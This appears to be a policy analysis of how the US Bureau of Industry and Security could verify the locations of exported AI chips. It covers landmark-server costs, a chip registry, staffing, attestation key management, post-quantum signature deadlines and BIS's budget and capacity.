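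A ranking that holds in 10 million scenarios is more reliable than one based on a single guess about costs. But the scenarios all come from one model, so an error in how it represents smugglers could affect every one of them. The simulation measured only detection. Location checks might also deter smugglers by making their work more expensive, though Feldgoise says it is impossible to know exactly how much. The comparison of results per dollar also doesn't show how much money an agency would need in total.

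Feldgoise also says that ping-based verification has "serious limitations". Voltgrid News, citing a Tech Times article on CSET's work, reports that the method cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart or show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would not trigger an alarm, because the chips are where they should be. Tech Times reports that an opponent with enough money could fake an approved location. It also reports that Nvidia supports the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors. Older chips, such as the H100s that smugglers have already moved in large numbers, would need other software or an on-site visit.

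These limits favour a combination of methods. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timed messages first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The 600 visits in the example follow that pattern. They would also find more problems than 600 random visits would, because officers would go only to places where a chip had already failed a check.

### What landmark servers would cost

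IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only location scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is little for a system meant to protect goods worth billions, and it is plausible only as the cost of part of the work.

The IAPS outline cites research that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and research that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. If each landmark is a rented cloud server at $100 a month, 80 of them cost $96,000 a year and 450 cost $540,000. The smaller network could run for several years on less than $1 million, but the larger one would cost more than that within two years.

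Rented cloud servers may not be good enough, because the regulator has to trust the cloud company, which controls the building, the clock and much of the network connection. IAPS wants landmarks with verifiable locations and secure timestamps, preferably connected directly to the internet providers that chip owners use. If each landmark needed a dedicated machine in a locked cage at $2,000 a month, 80 landmarks would cost $1.9 million a year and 450 would cost $10.8 million.

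Europe and the United States are also easy places to measure. The outline says that networks in less developed regions may send domestic traffic through another country, which makes nearby machines look far apart. It calls for particularly dense coverage near the borders between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea. Even in Europe, the 100 km figure is a median error, so half of the estimates could be off by more than that.

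The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* shows why a strict time limit requires more landmarks. It assumes that a message takes 0.03 ms per kilometre over the ordinary internet, about six times as long as light takes in fibre. A chip that has to answer within 6 ms must then be within 100 km of a landmark, because a 200 km round trip takes the full 6 ms. The post concludes that placing trusted servers that close to every sensitive chip might be prohibitive, although not impossible. But landmarks only have to be near approved data centres, many of which are close together. One landmark could serve all the data centres around Johor in Malaysia, while a remote data centre would need its own.

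The IAPS estimate of $1 million leaves little money for staff. At an illustrative $200,000 a year for each employee, including overheads, the five people needed to staff one desk around the clock would cost $1 million a year. The IAPS figure is believable for a network that runs mostly unattended and sends its flags to someone else's analysts, but it is not an estimate of the cost of enforcement.

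### What a registry would cost

A chip registry needs little computing power, since five million records fit on a laptop. The main expense is keeping the records correct, and how much this costs depends on which changes owners have to report.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. The requirement would cover transactions of more than 100 items in the export category for advanced AI computers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). Exporters would have a month from the start of a transaction to report it, and BIS would keep the reports in a database.

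The threshold keeps the work small. If a tenth of the five million chips change hands or move each year, in lots of 500, BIS would receive 1,000 reports. At two hours per report, it would need little more than one person to check them. Without a threshold, owners could file up to half a million reports, one for each chip.

But the threshold would let an owner move 100 eight-chip servers, or 800 chips, without telling anyone, because an item in that category can be a whole server. Even if the move was honest, the chips would fail their next location check and an analyst would have to review them. Larger moves would cause the same problem because of the month's delay in reporting. To support daily checks, a registry would need notice before chips move, and for much smaller lots, so BIS would have to handle many more reports than under the CNAS proposal.

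### The total

On this arithmetic, daily checks would not need the "vast infrastructure" that Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* says real-time tracking would require. Nvidia also already gives its tracking software away free, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The Tech Policy Press article calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale partly because it would also require reliable international cooperation and intensive verification. Its stronger point is that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and an investigator would have to find out which, because extra landmarks would only help locate the chip.

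The example needs 104 people (71 analysts, 28 visiting officers and a five-person desk), who would cost about $21 million a year. If each visit costs $10,000 in travel, 600 visits add $6 million. Landmarks add between $0.1 million and $10.8 million. The total is between $27 million and $38 million a year, or roughly $5 to $8 for each chip. This leaves out the cost of writing the software, testing its security and protecting the keys. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a modest fee on each exported chip could pay for the whole scheme.

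If the failure rate is 1 percent instead, and chips fail one at a time, the scheme needs almost 1,000 people and costs about $260 million a year, excluding landmarks. That is still only about $52 a chip. The money would be easier to find than the people, because a fee can rise in proportion to the work, while an agency may need years to recruit and train hundreds of investigators. An agency that had hired for a failure rate of 0.1 percent would end its first month with 45,000 unopened cases if the true rate was 1 percent.

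## The cryptographic work and the skills it takes

The estimate of $27 million to $38 million a year left out the verifier's software and the protection of its keys. Perhaps ten people could do that work, far fewer than the 71 analysts in the example. But a mistake in the software or the keys can affect all five million chips on the same night, whereas an analyst's mistake affects only one case.

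### The recurring tasks

| Task | What it demands | How failure shows | What only the chipmaker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the verifier's signing keys | Tamper-resistant hardware, backups, and access that needs several people | A lost key stops all verdicts; a stolen key may leave no sign | Nothing |
| Holding key ceremonies | A written script, key holders, witnesses and a recording | Nobody can later prove that no copy of the key left the room | Nothing, except for its own keys |
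| Obtaining and checking reference values | Staff who can read certificate and firmware formats, working to the chipmaker's release dates | Healthy chips fail after an unlisted firmware update | Produce and sign the values, and explain what they cover |
| Processing revocations | Quick action, and a rule for when the revocation service is down | Stolen keys keep passing, or sound chips fail together | Revoke the certificates it issued |
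| Testing verifier software | Security engineers and a stock of good and bad reports | Complaints if the software is too strict, silence if it is too lax | Supply test chips and explain odd results |
| Deciding when to distrust a class of chips | A hardware-security specialist, a lawyer and an official with authority | A long delay, or hundreds of thousands of chips flagged at once | Explain the flaw, then write and sign a fix |

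The verifier's signing key needs the most protection, because whoever holds it can issue a "pass" for any chip. Operators normally keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key. They can also log every verdict and check the verdicts that owners file against the log. A valid signature with no log entry means somebody else has used the key.

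Staff create the key at a ceremony, following a script in front of witnesses and usually a camera. They split the power to restore or replace it among five holders, at least three of whom must act together. If each holder is unreachable one day in five, independently of the others, the agency can't assemble three on about 6 percent of days. With seven holders and three still required, the figure falls to about 0.5 percent. Staff turnover becomes a security problem because if two of the original five resign and aren't replaced, the agency needs all three who remain and will fail to assemble them on nearly half of days.

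Reference values take more routine work. Nvidia has separate files for each driver version, for each variant of a card's start-up firmware (the VBIOS), and for the switches that connect chips. If a customer with 50,000 chips installs a new driver on Friday and the agency hasn't loaded the matching file, all 50,000 will fail that night, although nothing is wrong with them. The software should therefore report "no reference value found" separately from "wrong measurement", and send the first to the people who load the files instead of to the analysts. The agency could also make the opposite mistake and leave an old, vulnerable driver on the approved list, and no owner will complain about that mistake.

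Someone also has to check that each file is genuine. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains how to do this for one file format. The checker computes a fingerprint of the signing certificate, compares it with the fingerprint inside the file, and follows a three-level chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root. Notes on the IETF wiki suggest moving the file's reference to the certificate to a more standard place, because it is buried so deep in the data that it may be less useful.

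Quirks in a vendor's implementation can make a correct verifier reject a genuine device. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a processor that handles network traffic in data centres, stores its firmware fingerprints under an identifier that the relevant standard reserves for a different kind of data. A verifier that strictly followed the standard would misread them. Finding the cause requires someone who can read both the standard and the raw certificate.

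Inexperienced staff could make revocation checks insecure by copying the sample query in Nvidia's documentation. The query includes one option that skips checking the signature on the reply and another that leaves out the nonce. These options are fine for a demonstration, but in a live verifier they would let anyone who controlled the network connection report a stolen key as "good". Every test with genuine replies would still pass, so the team also has to test with forged replies, expired certificates and altered reports.

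### What a government can do with public keys alone

A government can do most of the daily checking without the chipmaker's secrets. Nvidia's Device Identity Services site offers public keys, certificate policies and, for some products, root certificates for download. With these, an agency can check signatures, follow certificate chains, confirm that reference files are genuine and time the replies to its landmark servers. It can also keep its own list of keys it no longer trusts, including keys the chipmaker hasn't revoked.

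If exporters filed each chip's public key in a chip registry before shipping, the verifier could require that exact key. A forged certificate for a nonexistent chip would then fail, even with a valid signature from the chipmaker.

An agency can't certify new device keys, because only the chipmaker has the signing keys for that. It also can't repair a faulty reference file. For example, Nvidia's troubleshooting guide lists an error in which a reference file assigns several measurements to the same position. Correcting the file would invalidate Nvidia's signature, so the agency would have to report the fault and wait for Nvidia to fix it.

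It's also hard to know what an approved measurement means. A matching value shows that the chip runs the code Nvidia approved, but not what that code does. A developer's post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, asks which parts of the driver the values cover. An agency would need Nvidia's answer, and probably some access to source code, before relying on those values in court.

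Nvidia also controls access to the data. It announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need an API key, a kind of password for software, to reach its attestation, reference-value and revocation services. An agency would then need an account with the company whose exports it regulates. The agency should have a written agreement with Nvidia that covers access, notice of new releases and phone support at night.

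### When device keys leak

Researchers reported in 2025 that they had extracted attestation keys from server processors, so a verifier should plan for the same to happen to AI chips. The damage depends on which keys an attacker gets. With one device key, they can impersonate one chip. A flaw that exposes the keys of a whole chip model undermines every verdict on that model. With one of the chipmaker's certificate-signing keys, an attacker can certify any number of chips that don't exist, unless the verifier also checks each public key against a registry.

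A verifier may never notice the theft of a single key, because an accomplice can use it to answer for the smuggled chip. The verifier would have a clue only if both copies of the key were used to reply, for example if one device identity answered from two distant places within a minute. The agency therefore needs to visit some randomly chosen sites whose chips pass every check, on top of the 600 visits a year to sites where a chip has failed.

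Public research or a chipmaker's warning is a more likely way for an agency to learn about a flaw in a whole model. Suppose the flaw affects a tenth of the five million chips. If the verifier marked them all as failed and analysts opened a case for each, the two-hour average would add up to a million hours, or about 590 years of work for one person. The response has to work differently:

1. A hardware-security specialist reads the research and asks the chipmaker which models it affects, whether an attacker needs physical access, and how long each chip takes. The answers may decide whether the flaw is useful to a smuggler with 10,000 chips or only to a laboratory with one.
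2. A named official decides how to treat the class in the meantime. "Unconfirmed" would usually be a better status than "failed", because most owners have done nothing wrong.
3. Investigators look for other evidence, such as inspections and signed inventories, starting with the riskiest owners.
4. If the chipmaker can fix the flaw, it releases new firmware and, where the design allows, certifies new keys. The agency loads the new reference values, gives owners a deadline and fails the old version after that date.
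5. Lawyers and engineers go back through earlier verdicts. A "pass" from a month when others could already extract the key is weak evidence of where the chip was.

Step 4 may be impossible if the flaw exposes a secret that the chip can't change. The agency would then have to keep tracking those chips through inspections and inventories for the rest of their working lives, and it would need enough officers to do that.

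For such an emergency, the agency needs at least a hardware specialist, an engineer who can change the verifier's rules, and an official who can approve the change. Each needs a deputy, which makes six people. The agency has to hire them before the flaw becomes public, and they can do the routine tasks the rest of the time.

### The move to quantum-resistant signatures

A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could forge the signatures that AI chips use today. Replacing those signatures would be a good test of an agency's skill because it would affect every key in the system, including some that nobody can change.

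Nvidia's H100 signs its attestation reports with a key on the elliptic curve P-384, which the factory burns into the chip. A certificate for one of Nvidia's reference files, reproduced on the IETF wiki, has a signature of the length that P-384 produces, so Nvidia also uses elliptic curves further up the chain. In some designs, the chip derives further keys from a built-in secret and a fingerprint of its firmware, so a firmware update changes those keys but not the secret. A chip also normally has a built-in public key, or a fingerprint of one, to check the first piece of firmware it loads.

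Attestation is less exposed than encryption to future quantum computers. A spy can record an encrypted message today and read it when a quantum computer arrives, but recording an attestation report is no use because the verifier checks it within seconds and the nonce prevents a replay. The danger begins only when someone can forge signatures, and that attacker needs nothing from the chip except its public key. If each forgery takes substantial resources, the chipmaker's root key is the obvious target. Hurst (2026) makes the general point in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that once an attacker can forge certificates under an old root, everyone who still trusts that root is exposed, even if they have already added its replacement.

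The deadlines for replacing current signature methods fall within the life of chips now on sale. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST will deprecate elliptic curves and RSA, another common signature method, at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). A presidential order of June 2026 requires quantum-resistant signatures on the most important federal systems by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A chip exported in 2028 that works for eight years would still be in use after all of these dates.

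These deadlines apply to the agency's own systems, not to a private data centre in Malaysia. But an agency that had replaced its own signatures by 2031 could still rely on P-384 signatures from the chips. It would have to decide whether a court should still accept them.

### The findings of late 2026

Two separate pieces of news made the transition more urgent within a few days. The first came on 30 November, when Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the replacement, ML-DSA, which is NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard. One result was a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the attack doesn't break ML-DSA. Even against the weakest version, it would need far more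 than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly.

The second concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. They did not name the algorithms, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the next day that the discovery was valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results.

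Cryptographers disagree about whether the NSA's guidance implies a new attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, and the public wording doesn't settle the question. The NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as the minimum for root certificates. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits, so the NSA might have listed the same algorithms without a new attack.

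On either reading, P-384 device keys are not the most urgent problem. An agency should look first at the parts around the chip, such as web connections, software signatures and landmark messages, because these may use 256-bit curves and the agency's engineers can update them. But Valsorda treats P-384 only as a stopgap, since attacks improve and quantum computers would break it too.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition for their most important systems. Britain kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional". Neither statement gives a reason to wait for a better algorithm before changing the design of new chips.

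For chips already in the field, the best hope is a firmware update while P-384 is still secure. In principle, the update could make each chip create an ML-DSA key and sign the new public key with its old device key. The verifier would record the new key, and someone who broke P-384 later couldn't alter that record. The chipmaker would have to write and sign the update, and the chip's security processor would need enough memory for it. Even after the update, if the chip still checks its first firmware with a vulnerable built-in key, an attacker who can forge that key's signatures could load firmware that misuses the new key or reports false measurements.

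Future chips can avoid this problem. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors how to change the algorithm a device uses to verify its firmware, and look elsewhere if the answer is to replace the board. Commerce could ask chipmakers the same question before it writes its rule. Chipmakers may also change their designs to win military customers, since new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

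The servers could easily handle the larger signatures. A signature at ML-DSA's highest level takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384. With ten signatures per check, daily checks of five million chips would produce about 230 gigabytes of signatures a day, or less than 3 megabytes a second. Knowing what to change is the difficult part. A competent team should be able to name the algorithm behind every device key, certificate, reference file, revocation reply, landmark message and verdict, and say who can replace each one.

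### NIST's validation queue

NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program gives some evidence of how fast government can review cryptography. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must buy modules that the programme has validated, such as HSMs and software libraries. An accredited laboratory tests each product, then NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report.

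As of early 2026, the last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The backlog was about six months, down from nearly two years in 2020. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* still puts the queue at close to two years, which matches NIST's older figure. ABI also estimates that the whole process, including laboratory work and consultants, takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000. NIST listed about 200 modules in process in August 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*.

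Much of the delay came from reviewers, often junior staff, having to read hundreds of pages of technical documents, some of them PDF files that they couldn't search. The NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, notes that vendors were also submitting more modules, and more complicated ones. The NIST laboratory responsible for the programme lost about 89 employees in a year, leaving 289. David Hawes, who manages the programme, told a federal advisory board that the progress on the backlog came "in spite of the loss". Government reviewers don't cause all of the delay, though. NIST points out that the next step may be up to the testing laboratory or the vendor.

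NIST has tried two kinds of reform. In 2024 it offered interim validations. Under the plan, which Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reproduces, reviewers would first take the vendors who asked for an interim validation, in queue order, and return to most of the others only later. The longer-term reform is automation. A draft guide from the NCCoE, open for comment until June 2026, describes test evidence in a structured form that software can check. NIST aims to finish validations in days.

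The queue matters most to an attestation service when its cryptographic modules change. An agency can buy an HSM that already has a certificate, but new quantum-resistant firmware for that HSM may need another validation. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that the software company SafeLogic submitted a quantum-resistant module on 19 May 2026. If validation took the average 348 days, the module would receive its certificate in early May 2027. At that pace, a module submitted on the day the president signed the Chip Security Act would be certified about 17 days before the deadline for Commerce's final rule.

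The programme is also a reason not to require a full government review before every driver release. A new version may replace a driver long before a 348-day review ends, and owners who updated promptly for security reasons would fail their checks in the meantime. A verifier would do better to accept properly signed reference values within hours and examine a sample of releases in depth afterwards. The comparison isn't exact, since NIST reviews many vendors' products against a detailed standard, while a verifier would deal with a few chipmakers. But NIST has decades of experience in this work and still needed years to shorten its queue.

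### What AI tools can take over

AI tools could take over part of the software work, including formal verification, in which an engineer writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and a computer checks the proof. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just those someone tested. Such proofs are slow to write by hand, but AI models are now good enough at mathematics to help. For example, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the lattice results, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

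A verifier is a good candidate for this method because its core is small and its rules are exact. An engineer could ask for a proof that the program never crashes on a malformed certificate, and another that it never returns "pass" unless the signature, nonce and measurements all match. AI tools could also generate thousands of bad reports for testing, compare each new reference file with the previous one and draft explanations of odd results. If the tools proved reliable at all these tasks, five or six people might be able to do the work of ten.

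However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If it omits the signature requirement for revocation replies, as Nvidia's sample query does, the proof will hold but the verifier will still accept a forged reply. The proof will also hold if the verifier misreads BlueField-3 because its specification follows the published standard. Someone who knows how real chips behave has to decide what the program should do, and that person needs more expertise than the programmers the tools replace.

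CIRG's work on the lattice results is a good example of experts and AI working together. Anthropic shared its findings with several members on 16 November, and the group published its assessment two weeks later. The group used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need, which cryptographers would otherwise have done by hand. The cryptographers still decided what to recommend and published the assessment under their group's name.

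An agency would need accountable people for similar reasons. Key holders and witnesses must be people who can testify that nobody copied the key, and giving an AI agent access to the HSM would create another way to misuse it. An official has to approve the rules for what counts as a pass and take responsibility for distrusting 500,000 chips, since owners may sue and foreign governments may complain. If BIS fines a company over a failed check, a person will have to explain the result to a judge.

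AI may also make emergencies more frequent. AI companies made the discoveries behind the December warnings, and chip designs will get the same scrutiny. An agency could save on programmers and still need its full emergency team of six, because two flaws in the same month would keep the whole team busy.

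## Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has the people, money and systems

BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, so an emergency team of six would be a small addition. But most BIS staff process licences, write rules or investigate exporters, and an attestation service also needs other skills. Of the four jobs, BIS already does a version of one, following up failures, and its licence records give it a start on another, the chip registry. It would have to build the other two, the checking servers and key management, almost from scratch, or get someone else to run them.

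### Funding and positions

BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by GAO, the congressional auditor. More than half of the 182 new positions went to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, whose work is mostly separate from export controls. It tries to keep technology from foreign adversaries, such as Chinese software in cars, out of American supply chains. The enforcement unit grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration, which reviews licence applications and writes the rules, went from 217 to 218, although BIS processed 53 percent more applications in 2023 than in 2013.

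| Fiscal year | Funding | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $93 million | 403 |
| 2024 | About $191 million | 585 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 830 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | 299 in enforcement alone |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 |

Congress recently raised the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but by much less than the administration wanted. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million, an increase of $112 million. House appropriators proposed the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), while the Senate committee proposed $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final figure was $235 million, which gave BIS about 39 percent of the increase it requested.

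For fiscal 2027 the administration wants $450 million and a total of 1,077 positions for the bureau. Some summaries, including Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, wrongly describe the 1,077 positions as additions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists the main additions: 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 specialised engineers. Another 40 officers would go overseas.

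The House funding bill again contains the full request (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*). The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The 2026 request also looked safe at this stage. If Congress granted the same share of the requested increase as last time, BIS would get about $319 million.

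### What the 2027 money would buy

*FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) breaks down the request that the under secretary who runs BIS presented to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million, and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The number of enforcement officials overseas would rise from 25 to 65. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, and another $20 million for Section 232 investigations, which examine whether imports threaten national security and often lead to tariffs.

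These items add up to about $211 million of the $215 million increase. Kessler did not mention an attestation service, cryptographers or a round-the-clock operation, and the remaining $4 million would not pay for the scheme in the earlier example, which cost at least $27 million a year. The 38 engineers and experts come closest to the staff such a service would need, but they would make technical assessments and licence determinations for enforcement cases, and some would serve as expert witnesses. Engineers qualified for that work may have no experience of running a verifier or protecting its keys.

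The request would add 370 people to the enforcement unit, more than enough to follow up failed checks in the example, which needed 71 analysts and 28 visiting officers. But BIS may not be able to spare a quarter of the new staff for that work, because it also needs them to clear a backlog. Kessler told the committee that enforcement staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

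Judging by Kessler's figures, the example probably also underestimated the cost of staff. It assumed $200,000 per position, but the enforcement increase comes to about $484,000 for each new position and the increase for engineers to about $308,000. Some of the difference is presumably one-off spending on equipment, vehicles and moves abroad, and an analyst should cost less than an armed agent. But if the 99 analysts and officers cost as much as the new enforcement staff, and the five people on the desk as much as the engineers, the whole scheme would cost $55 million to $66 million a year. That is $11 to $13 a chip, which a fee could still easily cover.

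### No plan for how many people it needs

An agency running an attestation system would need to know how many cases it would get and how long each would take. GAO found that, for its present work, BIS counts licences, end-use checks and enforcement actions but not the hours or staff they need. BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. The plan was meant to guide budgets from 2018 to 2022, but the budget requests stopped mentioning it after 2017. BIS could not tell GAO what had happened to the plan because the people who worked on it had left.

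BIS officials said, reasonably, that budgets are too volatile to make forecasting beyond a year worthwhile. They also produced a March 2024 workload assessment that they said used a staffing model, but when the auditors asked for the analysis behind it, the material they received did not include the model.

GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan and three changes to the way BIS works with other departments on licences. Commerce agreed with all four recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists them all as open. A Commerce estimate of the staff needed for location checks would therefore deserve some scepticism unless it showed how the figure was calculated, although the open recommendations don't prove that BIS has too few people.

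BIS has a better precedent of its own. When Commerce set up OICTS, it hired a contractor to estimate the office's workload and work out its structure and staffing. Commerce could do the same for an attestation unit, ideally using failure rates from a trial.

### Staff losses

At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 positions were vacant, which left about 533 people. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics, reports that headcount has since fallen by 101, or 19 percent, according to federal personnel data. That would put the staff at about 430. BIS aimed to add 100 people by July, which would have roughly restored its 2024 staffing. It would then have to double in size to fill 1,077 positions.

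The bureau has lost people who are hard to replace. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had gone, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had been held by three people. At least 13 senior officials left, nine of whom had been at the bureau for a decade or more. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked under the new administration, but the bureau loses their expertise whatever their reasons for leaving.

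Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, whose team compared ways of tracking chips, told Bloomberg that the cuts reduce BIS's capacity to draft and revise rules and to anticipate unintended consequences. An attestation scheme would need both skills from the start. For example, a badly drafted definition of "failed check" could generate a large number of harmless reports before the enforcement unit had hired staff to review them.

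### Slower licensing

The number of licences that BIS processed fell by about a quarter in 2025, according to two people who had seen the data. Bloomberg's source familiar with operations attributed this partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. Together, these two factors could explain roughly the whole drop. A 15 percent fall in applications leaves 85 percent of the old workload, and losing 43 of 365 days cuts that by another 12 percent, to 75 percent. (This counts some of the effect twice if companies filed fewer applications because of the shutdown.) The fall in output alone is therefore weak evidence that BIS became less productive.

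Licences to export older chips and advanced circuits to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data that the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members. The average for all licences in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. The two groups of licences differ, and the trade association has an interest in showing that BIS is slow. The shutdown can't have caused these delays, because it didn't begin until the autumn. A more likely cause is a pause in licence processing that began shortly after the new administration took office and, according to Bloomberg, lasted for months.

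Another possible cause is that Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day. The person familiar with operations accepted that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog. Having a senior official review nearly every case would not work for attestation. In the example, analysts open 5,000 cases a month, or nearly 240 each working day, and most cases are resolved by a driver update. Junior staff would need the authority to close such cases themselves.

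The shutdown is a problem for any service that has to run continuously. The servers could keep running for 43 days without much attention, but about 7,000 unexplained failures would accumulate in that time if the analysts were furloughed. A smuggler would also have six weeks to move chips. In a permit system with 30-day permits, a shutdown that also stopped the servers would eventually stop every chip. Commerce could try to have the operators classed as essential, or choose an operator whose pay doesn't depend on annual appropriations.

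### The November 2026 chip rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took on a lot of new licensing work on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect. The rule has two main requirements. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre, in any country, also needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

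"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for comparing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is small for an AI data centre, and sites that pool their computing count together toward the threshold.

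BIS will review the remote-access applications case by case. An officer will have to work out who really owns a cloud company's customers. Those customers may change after the licence is issued, and a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs a new licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them. If reviews took 76 days, the average that chip exporters reported in 2025, a data centre that applied after the first two weeks would get its licence too late.

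The rule also formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but this saves BIS no work because BIS never enforced it. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case. It may get more work from the Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies linked to those on BIS's lists. That rule is suspended only through 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). BIS also has to read public comments on the remote-access rule, which are due by 19 January. If the president signed the Chip Security Act on 31 December, these dates would fall within the first seven weeks of Commerce's work on it.

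The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so it is unclear how much of the rule BIS wrote. The announcement gives no reason for this arrangement. BIS may have lacked the people to draft the rule, or the White House may have wanted a policy that BIS's leaders did not. Either way, other departments can evidently lend BIS people to write a rule, but borrowing people to run a service for years would be much harder.

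The rule would help in setting up a chip registry. Under it, BIS receives licence applications for chips going to five countries where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is high, and reports on many of the exports that don't need a licence. These records would cover the places where a registry should start, though they would not amount to a registry.

### Whether BIS's systems could hold a chip registry

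BIS processes licence applications in an unclassified system called CUESS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review the applications in USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system. BIS keeps background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified SharePoint site, and sends some other information by classified email.

Officials in the other departments told GAO that they struggle to find the information they need. Few of them can open the SharePoint site. The Energy Department doesn't always know that a background report exists, because BIS doesn't load the reports into USXPORTS. Some reviewers have recommended refusing a licence just to start the formal dispute process, which gives everyone access to the full file. USXPORTS has also had long outages, during which BIS has let the other departments use CUESS.

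Adding a chip registry to this arrangement would be awkward. A licensing system has one record for each application, even if the licence covers 20,000 chips, while the registry would need a record for each chip. The owner, location and status in each record could also change many times. Owners abroad would have to report changes, and the verifier's software would have to read the records automatically every day. Analysts would also want to compare the registry with classified intelligence about smugglers.

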